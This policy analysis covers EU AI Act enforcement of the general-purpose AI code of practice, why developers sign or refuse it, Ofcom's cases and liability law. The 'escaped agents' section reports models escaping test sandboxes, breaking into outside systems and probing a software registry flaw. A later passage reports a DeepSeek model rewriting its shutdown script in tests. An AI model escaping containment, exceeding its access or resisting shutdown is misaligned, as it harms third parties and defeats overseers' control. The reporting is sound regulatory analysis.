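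The Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. In EU competition law, a company can leave a simple request unanswered without risking a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a developer risks a fine for silence only after a second request, so the Commission seems to use the term in much the same way here.

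Mätzler wrote *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He concludes that the Office now expects a provider to have checked which rules apply to its models, drafted its documentation, and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. This goes slightly further than the Act, which requires a company that has not signed to comply with Articles 53 and 55 but not to organise its work by the code's chapters. If the Office's questions do follow the chapters, the code will become a checklist even for companies that have not signed, because those with their own methods will have to explain them in the code's terms.

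Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Mondaq (2026), the questions reportedly went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the Office also asked what each company does when a model breaks out of its test environment. A signatory should be able to answer many of these questions from its safety framework and model reports.

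Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said some providers received no request because the Commission had been in very close contact with them in recent months. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions. In both cases the Commission seems to have selected companies by how much they had already told it, rather than by whether they had signed the code. Signing may help indirectly, because signatories have more regular contact with the Office.

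### The escaped agents

The first serious test of the rules came from incidents before the Commission could enforce them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which left the models with internet access they should not have had. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar incident that Google reported in September.

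All three companies have signed the Safety and Security chapter, which requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model. The incidents involve that risk, but a signatory can have an accident without breaking the code. The AI Office needs to know what the companies expected their models to do, how they isolated the tests, and how quickly they noticed the problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The questions covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about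 the incidents to October and says the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU. Mondaq reports that both companies received requests in August. Both accounts could be right if the Office asked about general security practices first and the particular incidents later.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question could matter for the code as well as for these two companies, because many of the safeguards that signatories choose only work if people can see what a model is doing.

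On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not publicly accused either company of breaking the Act or the code.

### Does the Act apply to a model that is still under test?

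The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8) of the Act rather than the code. The article excludes research, testing and development of a model from the Act until the developer places the model on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Commission has no power over the incidents because they happened during tests.

According to Faisal, Commission officials think the exclusion stops protecting a developer once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory. People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

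The officials' reading makes practical sense, because it would be odd for a law about systemic risk not to cover a model that had attacked someone, but it is harder to reconcile with the text. Article 2(8) excludes an activity regardless of how it turns out. The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system outside the laboratory to gather data about it. A model that gets out by accident does not fit that definition very well.

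The Commission has a stronger argument if the model was already on the EU market when it was tested, because Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. Faisal lists Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model among those involved in Anthropic's incidents, which suggests that the Article 2(8) defence could work for some of these models but not others.

If the model that escaped is unreleased, the Commission could act less directly by treating the escape as evidence about the developer's *released* models, for instance if the company assessed them in the same kind of test environment. A developer that did not foresee an escape may also have underestimated what its other models can do.

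Signatories have promised more than Article 2(8) seems to require. They test at trigger points during development, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that their commitments on serious incidents apply throughout a model's life, not only after release. But a code can only help a company show compliance with the Act, and cannot extend the Act to something it excludes. If the lawyers are right about testing, the Commission might be unable to fine a signatory for breaking a promise about an unreleased model. It could still consider the broken promise when deciding how far to trust the company on other matters.

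### What OpenAI reported

Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents whether or not they have signed the code. Signatories also need to meet the code's deadlines and have the staff and procedures to track, document and report relevant information and to correct the problem.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but did not report two others, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. The other, in May, involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made it public in September and alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm the allegation and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

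A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems and said that the AI Office was in contact with the company. The lack of a report does not establish a breach. Euractiv points out that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty rather narrowly. The code does not resolve this, since its deadlines also cover only serious incidents, so a company can still decide that an incident falls below the threshold and not report it.

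The RubyGems case may reveal more about how OpenAI tracks incidents than about how it reports them. Outsiders publicly described the incident about four months after it happened. OpenAI either had not noticed what its agents were doing, which would raise doubts about the monitoring that the code requires, or had noticed and judged it too minor to report, a decision it could at least explain to the Office.

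The Commission had already urged developers in early September to take incident reporting seriously. OpenAI later disclosed further cases of unexpected model behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. It did so under pressure from journalists, researchers and its own staff as well as the regulator, so the code was only partly responsible for these steps.

### Did signing make a visible difference?

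OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code but still received formal questions, and the Office did not accept their voluntary documents as sufficient. Virkkunen has not publicly treated adherence to the code as evidence that a company is careful. According to Noovo Info's *L'UE s'inquiète d'une course à l'IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026), she said in October that competition was so fierce that companies did not seem to spend enough time and resources testing their models.

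The Commission has nonetheless been fairly patient. It moved from voluntary documents to formal requests and then to follow-up questions, and it has apparently not yet used its power to test a model. This patience could reflect the more trusting treatment it promised signatories, a new regulator's caution about a first case that might fail on Article 2(8), or simply its usual preference for talking first.

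Telling these explanations apart would require a similar incident at a company that refused to sign, and none has become public. The developers whose agents are known to have broken into outside organisations have signed the code, but this does not mean that the code made their testing worse. Most leading developers have signed, and companies that run ambitious security tests and publish what went wrong are more likely to have publicly known incidents.

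If the Commission opens proceedings, the code will probably matter more. The companies could cite their safety frameworks and testing records to argue that they took reasonable care, but the Commission could use the same documents to show that the companies had recognised the risk of escape and prepared for it badly.

### Staffing, pace and the November letter

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Just before its enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. A month earlier, Agence Europe had reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The two counts probably include many of the same people. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the scientific panel can add expertise, but each investigation still needs officials who can read the evidence and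 defend a decision in court.

According to Lawfare, the policy organisation Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about four times the present safety staff. A larger team would help most with questions the code leaves to companies, such as whether a test was good enough. Officials can check whether a company missed a deadline without much technical knowledge, but they may need weeks of expert work to challenge a biology evaluation.

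In November 2026, Pour Demain, The Future Society, CeSIA, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell signed an open letter to the European Council, the EU's heads of state and government. They asked the EU to enforce the Act and the code fully, following the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also objected that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about computing power and test results (Uuk summarises the letter).

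Evidence that signatories follow a code seems to rest largely on their own declarations. Even when outside evaluators test a signatory's model, the company usually finds them and decides what access they get. The AI Office has the legal power to check a company's claims, but it may lack the staff to do so for more than a few models a year.

The complaint about pace is less convincing so far. Nearly five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the reports of formal proceedings, but the Commission had no enforcement powers for the first part of that time. Its investigation of X under the Digital Services Act took two years, from December 2023 to December 2025, to produce a fine. The AI Office is moving quickly by that standard, although a frontier AI company might replace a model several times during a two-year case.

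The Commission generally answers its critics by saying that the law is adequate. Virkkunen said this about rogue agents in October, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford to advise on testing models and opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, steps it describes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The whistleblower channel partly addresses the worry about self-declarations, because an employee may know that a company's report leaves something out. But the letter mainly asked the EU to use its existing rules on testing, rather than write new ones, and to check what companies say. The Commission can meet that request only by taking those steps.

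### Ofcom's cases

Ofcom has a longer record, but its early cases give little evidence of how it treats companies that follow its codes. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. In November it fined Itai Tech £50,000 for lacking proper age checks on a site that used AI to make nude images from photographs of clothed people. In December it fined AVS Group, a pornography company, £1 million for the same failing.

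None of these companies could have used section 49 as a defence, because that section covers neither the duty to answer Ofcom's questions nor the age-check duty for services that publish their own pornography. Itai Tech is the clearest example of Ofcom punishing the provider of an AI tool, but Ofcom fined it over children's access to the site, not the harm to the people in the pictures.

A less formal case involved the codes more directly. In October 2025 Ofcom announced that two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, had introduced hash-matching to find known child sexual abuse images after it raised concerns with them. The codes recommend this measure for file-sharing services at high risk. Ofcom in effect used the code to decide what the companies needed to fix, and most other providers are likely to experience it the same way. However, the companies changed their practice under pressure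 and did not defend themselves by showing that they had already taken every recommended measure.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risks, took appropriate steps to stop UK users from seeing illegal images, and removed such images quickly once it knew about them. It is also looking at how X protects children from pornography.

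X could rely on section 49 for the duties to prevent and remove illegal content if it had taken all the relevant measures. In January those measures dealt mainly with what users post, and they did not include hash-matching for intimate images, which Ofcom added later in the year. So X might have followed the whole code while its own chatbot was producing much of the material. Section 49 would not help with the risk assessment. The Act requires a provider to reassess risk before making a significant change to its service, and Ofcom could argue that giving users a powerful image generator was such a change. No published finding in the case appears to rest on section 49.

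No company seems to have successfully relied on section 49 in any other published Ofcom decision or court judgment. This is weak evidence about how well the protection works. A company that clearly takes the recommended measures gives Ofcom little reason to investigate, and if Ofcom makes enquiries and is satisfied, it may drop the matter without a public decision. Ofcom also began with some of the easiest targets, including sites that had no age checks or refused to reply. The protection will get a proper test only when a company can prove it took every relevant measure and Ofcom still believes its users are in danger.

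## Why do some developers sign the EU code and others refuse?

Developers had to decide whether to sign the EU code about a year before the Commission could fine anyone, so they were partly guessing how the Commission would treat them later. Most leading American and European developers signed. Meta refused, xAI signed one chapter, and none of the leading Chinese developers has signed. The companies gave different reasons, but the choice also depends on whether a company expects the Commission to check up on those that refuse.

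### What the Commission offers signatories

The European Commission plans to focus on whether signatories keep to the code. A signatory can therefore predict most of the questions it will face, because officials will start from measures it has already agreed to. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the benefit as "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden".

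The Commission also promises signatories more trust, on the grounds that they are open about what they do. The promise is fairly vague, and a company could hardly enforce it. In practice, officials might accept a summary of some test results where they would otherwise ask for everything.

The Commission made a more concrete promise about the early months. It accepted that companies would need time to introduce some measures, such as those on cybersecurity. If a signatory had not finished, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it, and would not necessarily consider it to have broken its commitments. The Commission allowed this because the code had only just appeared, so a company that still lacks basic security measures in December 2026 can expect much less patience.

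*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments when it sets a fine, but does not guarantee a smaller one.

Law firms disagreed about how much legal protection signing the code provides. RPC told clients in *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) that companies that sign the code and comply with it "will be deemed to comply" with the Act. The AI Act does not give the code that effect, although Ofcom's codes have it for online services in the UK. Crowell & Moring wrote in *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) that the code "does not provide legal certainty" because adherence is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Crowell & Moring was closer to the law, though a company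 can value knowing what the regulator will ask even if it cannot be certain of the outcome.

### What the Commission expects from everyone else

A company that does not sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet its legal duties. The Commission suggests doing this through a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code.

Suppose a developer uses only its own staff to test its models for dangerous abilities. In its gap analysis, it would note that the code requires qualified outside evaluators, and it would have to explain why its own team is just as likely to find problems, perhaps because team members report directly to the board and can delay a release. The developer would do the same for every other measure it had replaced or left out. The Safety and Security chapter contains many measures, so the analysis could easily be long.

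The Commission also warns these companies that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply and will usually need more detail from them. The requests could come at any point in a model's life and cover changes made after release, which might burden a developer that updates its model every few weeks. On the Commission's reasoning, a company could reduce these requests by volunteering good documents. The AI Office's first formal requests fit that explanation fairly well, since it seems to have chosen companies mainly by how little they had already told it.

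### The terms of signing

A company can sign or withdraw at any time and can choose which chapters to sign. A company with no systemic-risk model can still sign the Safety and Security chapter if it names the models it will apply the chapter to. If the AI Office updates the code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so no company has to accept future changes in advance.

These terms make signing less risky for a company that is unsure about the code, but withdrawing could still be awkward. The company would then have to show compliance by other means, probably to officials who had already read its safety framework and knew its weak points. If it withdrew soon after receiving difficult questions, it would also raise the suspicion that it had something to hide.

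### Who has signed

The European Commission publishes a list of signatories. In September 2026 it had 21 full signatories, plus xAI.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
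| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, and all the leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek |

The list used to be longer. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 companies among the first to sign, and the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* listed 29 in April 2026. It is unclear whether some companies withdrew, stopped making models or merged. No major developer seems to have left, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed in 2025 and were still on the list in September 2026.

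### What the signatories said

Several companies signed without much enthusiasm. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it hoped the code would help Europeans get secure AI tools quickly, but remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. It also thought the final text supported Europe's economic goals better than the first version. Google had commented on the drafts, so it may have found the code easier to accept because the drafters had met some of its objections.

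OpenAI was more positive about the code, seeing it as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that a year later, as enforcement approached, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the code. OpenAI also has an online form for complaints about its compliance with the Copyright chapter.

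Mistral, the French developer, signed the EU code soon after asking the EU to delay the law behind it. In early July 2025, its chief executive joined those of more than 40 European companies in asking for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models (Euronews, 2025). The Commission declined. Once the duties were certain to apply, Mistral had to show compliance, and the code was the only ready-made way to do it. Signing therefore does not mean that Mistral had changed its mind about the law.

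Companies may also sign to gain a say in how the code is interpreted. Signatories that join the AI Office's taskforce help to coordinate guidance, technical developments and research, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The taskforce first met in January 2026, and its members can argue for their preferred reading of a vague measure before the Office settles on one. A company outside the taskforce may still be held to that reading if officials use it to judge the company's gap analysis.

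### Why Meta refused

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. The same day, Microsoft's president told Reuters (2025) that his company probably would. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went further than the Act, and that it would slow AI progress in Europe and harm European companies.

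Kaplan had a reasonable case that the code goes further than the Act. For example, signatories promise to test models at set points during development, while the Act excludes at least some of this pre-release testing. A company that signs lets the AI Office hold it to commitments that the law may not require. A developer with plenty of lawyers could sensibly accept only the legal duty and argue about its limits later.

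His point about legal uncertainty is weaker. Article 55 of the Act is even vaguer than the code, and Meta must comply with it if it puts a systemic-risk model on the EU market. Signing would have left Meta unsure how officials will read the code's many vague words, but refusing leaves it with more uncertainty about whether the Commission will accept Meta's own methods.

Google had a similar worry about harm to European companies but signed anyway. This worry is mainly an objection to the law itself, which applies to companies whether or not they sign the code.

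Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories to the general-purpose code in September 2026, but by 1 August it had signed the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, saw this as a change of attitude by a company that had opposed European rules on ideological grounds. It seems just as likely that Meta objected to what the general-purpose code contains, rather than to codes in general. The Commission offers signatories of the labelling code similar benefits, including legal certainty and less administrative work, but that code deals with how companies mark and label content and does not commit Meta to showing the AI Office how it tests its most powerful models.

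### Why xAI signed one chapter

xAI accepted the Safety and Security chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach", TechInformed reported. This is a slightly surprising choice if companies mainly want to avoid work, because xAI accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and refused the two short ones.

xAI is unlikely to have saved much by refusing the short chapters, because the Act's transparency and copyright duties still apply to it. What xAI avoided was a promise to meet those duties in the code's particular way, for instance by following the code's rules on web crawling. A company that expects lawsuits from rightsholders might not want to give them a list of extra promises to check, though xAI's complaint about overreach does not establish that this was its reason.

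### Where the Chinese developers stand

No Chinese company had signed the code by August 2025, and none of the leading Chinese model developers had signed it a year later. The same developers had also not signed the labelling code, which about 190 organisations had signed by early August 2026, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The article named only one Chinese signatory, Lenovo, which mainly makes computers.

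Huxiu describes the developers as caught between the EU and China. If they commit to EU rules and expand there, they may run into Chinese limits on sending frontier model weights abroad. If they stay out, they face higher compliance costs in the EU and have less influence over how its rules develop. The article covered the labelling code, but the same pressures would apply to the general-purpose code, which involves disclosing much more information about a company's models.

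European customers do not seem to be pushing Chinese developers to sign. Huxiu reports that the German engineering company Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software, and that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% by moving to a DeepSeek model. Many customers can download these models and run them on their own computers. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw such a model, but it would struggle to recall copies that customers had already downloaded. It might also find it harder to collect a fine from a company with few assets in the EU. Chinese developers may therefore see less risk in refusing than Meta does.

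Chinese developers that refuse to sign may still have safety policies that resemble the code. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*). Every signatory to the EU code has to assess almost the same four risks. DeepSeek seems to have drawn at least partly on Chinese sources, since ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) traces its red lines to a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

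DeepSeek could use the policy as the start of a gap analysis. The policy requires separate approval for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. This is sensible because a company cannot take weights back once it releases them. The policy also sorts models into three risk tiers, and a committee of at least seven people must approve releasing the weights of any model in the upper two.

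DeepSeek's lowest tier might be harder to defend. It covers models that are less capable in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight models already available. If one of those open-weight models is dangerous, a slightly weaker model could be dangerous too. DeepSeek could answer that even models in the lowest tier have to pass a safety assessment, and that the EU code also exempts a model from its security commitment if people can already download a more capable one.

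The assessment would need to be good. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Officials reading a gap analysis would want to know how DeepSeek had tested for this behaviour and what result would have led it to stop a release.

### A simple model of the choice

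A rough calculation with invented figures can show when signing makes financial sense. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €10 billion, so its largest possible fine is €300 million.

If the developer signs, it spends €20 million on following the code. It then has a 1% chance of a fine, which would be €150 million because the Commission gives it some credit for its commitments. The expected fine is therefore €1.5 million, and the total expected cost is €21.5 million.

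If the developer refuses to sign, it spends only €12 million on its own methods, including the gap analysis. But it also has a 4% chance of the full €300 million fine, which adds an expected cost of €12 million. The total is €24 million, which is €2.5 million more than the cost of signing.

Now let *p* be the chance of a fine for a company that refuses. Refusing costs the same as signing when

12 + 300*p* = 21.5

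which gives a *p* of about 3.2%. If the company thinks its chance of a fine is lower than that, refusing is cheaper. A fairly small change in how seriously companies take the Commission could therefore change their decision.

The result also depends on the other figures. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the chance of a fine for refusing at 4%.

| Invented case | Expected cost of signing | Expected cost of refusing | Signing is cheaper if the chance of a fine for refusing is above |
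|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | €21.5 million | €24 million | 3.2% |
| Extra information requests cost a company that refuses €3 million | €21.5 million | €27 million | 2.2% |
| A company that refuses would also be fined only €150 million | €21.5 million | €18 million | 6.3% |
| Turnover and fines are four times as large | €26 million | €60 million | 1.2% |

The last row suggests that the biggest companies have the most reason to sign, because fines grow with turnover while the cost of writing a safety framework probably grows much more slowly. Meta is an exception. It may have thought a fine very unlikely, or cared about something the model leaves out, such as keeping its freedom to argue about what the Act requires.

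The model also leaves out some reasons to sign. The Commission can restrict or withdraw an AI model, which could cost a developer far more than a fine, and some customers may prefer a supplier that has signed. Developers that already had safety frameworks would also spend less on following the code than the model assumes, so signing might cost some of them less than refusing even without the threat of a fine.

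But the Commission's offer will persuade a company that would save money by refusing only if the threat of enforcement is credible. So far the evidence is mixed. The AI Office has sent formal requests to dozens of developers, but it has a small staff and has not fined anyone under these rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

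The first cases could also make signing look less attractive. The two companies that the Commission is reportedly preparing to investigate, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both signed. Their agents broke into other organisations' systems, so the cases are probably weak evidence of how the Commission treats signatories in general. But if a company concluded that its chance of a fine was 4% whether or not it signed, signing would cost €26 million and refusing €24 million. The Commission may need to show that it also investigates companies that refuse, because otherwise some signatories could reasonably wonder what they gained by signing.

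### Is the code really voluntary?

The Commission suggests that companies that refuse to sign the code still compare themselves with it, and they may also have to answer more questions. Critics can fairly question whether the code is voluntary in any useful sense.

Some of the code's supporters expected this and welcomed it. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* urged the Commission to adopt the code even if the big American companies would not sign. It argued that the code's measures would then become the official way to assess compliance, and that companies that had not signed "will be compelled to comply in any case" if they wanted access to the European market. Mätzler's reading of the AI Office's first requests suggests this is starting to happen.

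The Commission says the code is voluntary and that companies may show compliance by other adequate means, such as the gap analysis. It attributes the extra requests to gaps in the AI Office's knowledge and does not present them as a penalty for refusing to sign. EU sources also told TechInformed that signing was up to each company.

This answers part of the objection. Even without a code, the Act would require a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, and officials would have to judge its methods against the text of Article 55 alone or against whatever other leading developers were doing. With a gap analysis, the company at least knows in advance what its methods will be compared with.

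Explaining a difference is also less of a burden than removing it. The developer in the earlier example could keep using its own testers if it showed that they found problems as reliably as outsiders would. But the code would in effect be mandatory if officials rejected every such explanation or demanded more evidence than any company could afford to provide.

No published decision yet settles whether the code is voluntary where it goes further than the Act. Suppose a company that had not signed wrote in its gap analysis that it does not test unreleased models at the code's trigger points because the Act does not cover them, and suppose it was right about the law. If the AI Office accepted this as a complete answer, the code would be voluntary on that point. If the Office treated the gap as a failing, it would be enforcing a promise the company had never made, and Meta's complaint would look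 much stronger.

Smaller developers are probably under more pressure to sign. A company the size of Meta can pay lawyers and engineers to defend its own method of compliance. A start-up that has just crossed the systemic-risk threshold may have little choice but to sign, since justifying an alternative could cost it more than following the code.

### Can a weak developer gain credit by signing?

The opposite worry is that signing is too easy. Any provider can sign, and so can a company that might become one. Once the Commission has confirmed the signature, the company can appear on the public list alongside Google. The Commission does not check the company's safety practices first.

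A customer could easily take a company's place on the list of signatories for a seal of approval, especially after reading advice like RPC's. RPC said that a company must comply with the code as well as sign it, but the list shows only who has signed. Outsiders cannot easily check whether signatories comply, because the companies publish at most summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports.

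Signing the code does not seem to guarantee good compliance. In January 2026, after most major developers had signed, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major AI companies seemed slow to meet the Act's disclosure duties and that their disclosures remained vague. The objection to self-declarations in the open letter of November 2026, which Uuk summarised, also applies here.

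In the invented example, suppose the same developer signs but does only the paperwork, with weak tests behind it, and spends €8 million instead of €20 million. Its chance of a fine rises to 4%, but the Commission still gives it credit for its commitments and would fine it only €150 million. Its expected cost is €14 million, compared with €21.5 million for signing and doing the work properly. Doing only the paperwork would remain cheaper until the chance of a fine reached 9%.

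If the Commission instead gave no credit for a promise the company never tried to keep, the fine would be €300 million and a 4.5% chance would be enough. The Commission therefore has good reason to reserve lower fines for companies that made a serious effort, and the Act's wording allows this.

Signing has one real drawback for a weak developer, which must give the AI Office its framework, its reasons for releasing a model and samples of its test results. Officials can use all of these against it. A company that refuses must also report its measures, but it has more control over what it volunteers at first. A careless developer might therefore be easier to catch after signing, if someone at the AI Office has the time and expertise to read what it sends. The Commission's promise of more trust makes sense for companies whose documents officials have read closely and found sound, but extending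 that trust to a company only because it had signed would be risky.

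## Does following a code protect a company in court or under other laws?

Following a code gives a company only limited protection. A regulator may be satisfied with a company that follows an endorsed code, but a person injured by the company's product or a publisher whose books the company copied can still sue. The court then applies the ordinary law on negligence, copyright or defective products. It can usually consider the company's record of following the code as evidence, but that record does not decide the case.

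### Ofcom's codes in court

Under section 50 of the Online Safety Act, in *Codes of practice about duties*, failing to follow a code does not in itself make a provider liable to legal proceedings. The section also lets either side use a code as evidence in court, and requires the court to take a provision of a code into account if it is relevant and was in force at the time in question.

Someone suing a company cannot win just by proving that it ignored one of Ofcom's measures. Proof that the company took them all is not enough for it to win either, because deemed compliance under section 49 of the Online Safety Act covers only duties under that Act.

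Suppose a video service takes every measure in the children's codes, but its recommendation system keeps showing self-harm videos to a 14-year-old, who then badly injures herself. Her parents sue for negligence on her behalf. They would first have to show that the service owed her a duty of care. They might fail, because English courts seldom hold a company responsible for harm that other people cause. If they succeeded, the service could cite the codes as evidence that it took reasonable care, and the parents might reply with emails showing that its staff knew the measures were not working. The court could then find the service negligent, even though Ofcom would have to treat it as complying with its child-safety duties.

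The rule on timing helps companies a little. A court hearing a claim about an intimate image posted in January 2026 would not have to consider the hash-matching measure that Ofcom added later that year. It could still ask whether a careful company would have used the technology.

A company deemed to comply with the Act's privacy duty must still comply with data protection law. A service that scans uploads with a recommended tool still needs a lawful basis for using people's data, and users can claim compensation if unlawful scanning harms them.

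### Why the Copyright chapter does not settle a copyright claim

The Copyright chapter helps a provider show that it has the copyright policy the AI Act requires, but a copyright owner who sues has to prove that the company used the work without permission in a way that no exception allows. The chapter leaves that question to national courts and ultimately the EU's Court of Justice. According to CADE, the Commission emphasised in its opinion on the code that taking part does not replace a company's wider duties under EU law, particularly on copyright. The law firm note DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General-Purpose AI Models* adds that signatories are not presumed to comply with data protection law either.

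Training data is one likely source of disputes. EU law lets a developer copy works for text and data mining if it can lawfully access them and the owner has not reserved the right in a suitable form. The code's signatories promise to obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages web crawlers should avoid, and other appropriate protocols. But the code leaves developers and rightsholders to agree on those other protocols in voluntary talks, which DAC Beachcroft expects to be difficult. Meanwhile, a newspaper might reserve its rights in a form that a developer's crawler does not recognise. If a court accepts that form as valid, the developer has infringed copyright, even if it obeyed every protocol agreed so far.

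A model's output raises a similar problem, because the code requires only "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing output. A filter that blocks almost all copied song lyrics might well be proportionate, but a songwriter whose lyrics get through can still sue.

Following the chapter may help more when the court decides how much the company must pay. Under EU rules on enforcing intellectual property, an infringer must pay damages if it knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing. A developer that followed the chapter can argue that it had no such grounds, although the court can still order it to stop infringing. This argument would be much weaker if the owner had already complained through the contact point that the chapter requires.

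### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. People can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files.

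Defects in AI can be hard to prove, so the directive sometimes requires courts to presume that a product is defective. A court must do so, for instance, if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

The EU code is voluntary, so breaking a commitment in it does not trigger this presumption. The claimant would have to show a breach of the AI Act itself, and even that might not be enough. Article 55 of the Act is mandatory, but it deals with systemic risks, and it is debatable whether it counts as a product safety requirement.

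If a diabetes app built on a general-purpose model recommended a dangerous dose of insulin, the patient could sue the app's maker, and perhaps also the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. If the developer had skipped its tests for cyberattacks, the court would not presume a defect on that basis, because those tests have nothing to do with insulin. But the court would probably have to presume that the app was defective if its maker had ignored a relevant safety requirement in the EU's medical device rules.

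Following the code could help the developer in two ways. If the patient claimed that the developer had breached Article 55, its records might show that it had complied. They might also support a defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But this defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, so the developer could not rely on its own tests having missed a flaw that a university laboratory had already published. The directive also excuses defects that result from complying with legal requirements, but this would rarely help a signatory, because the code is not mandatory.

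These defences are limited because the code mostly covers how a company manages risk, while the directive concerns whether the product was safe. The patient could prove the defect directly by showing that the app gives dangerous doses, even if the company's documentation is good.

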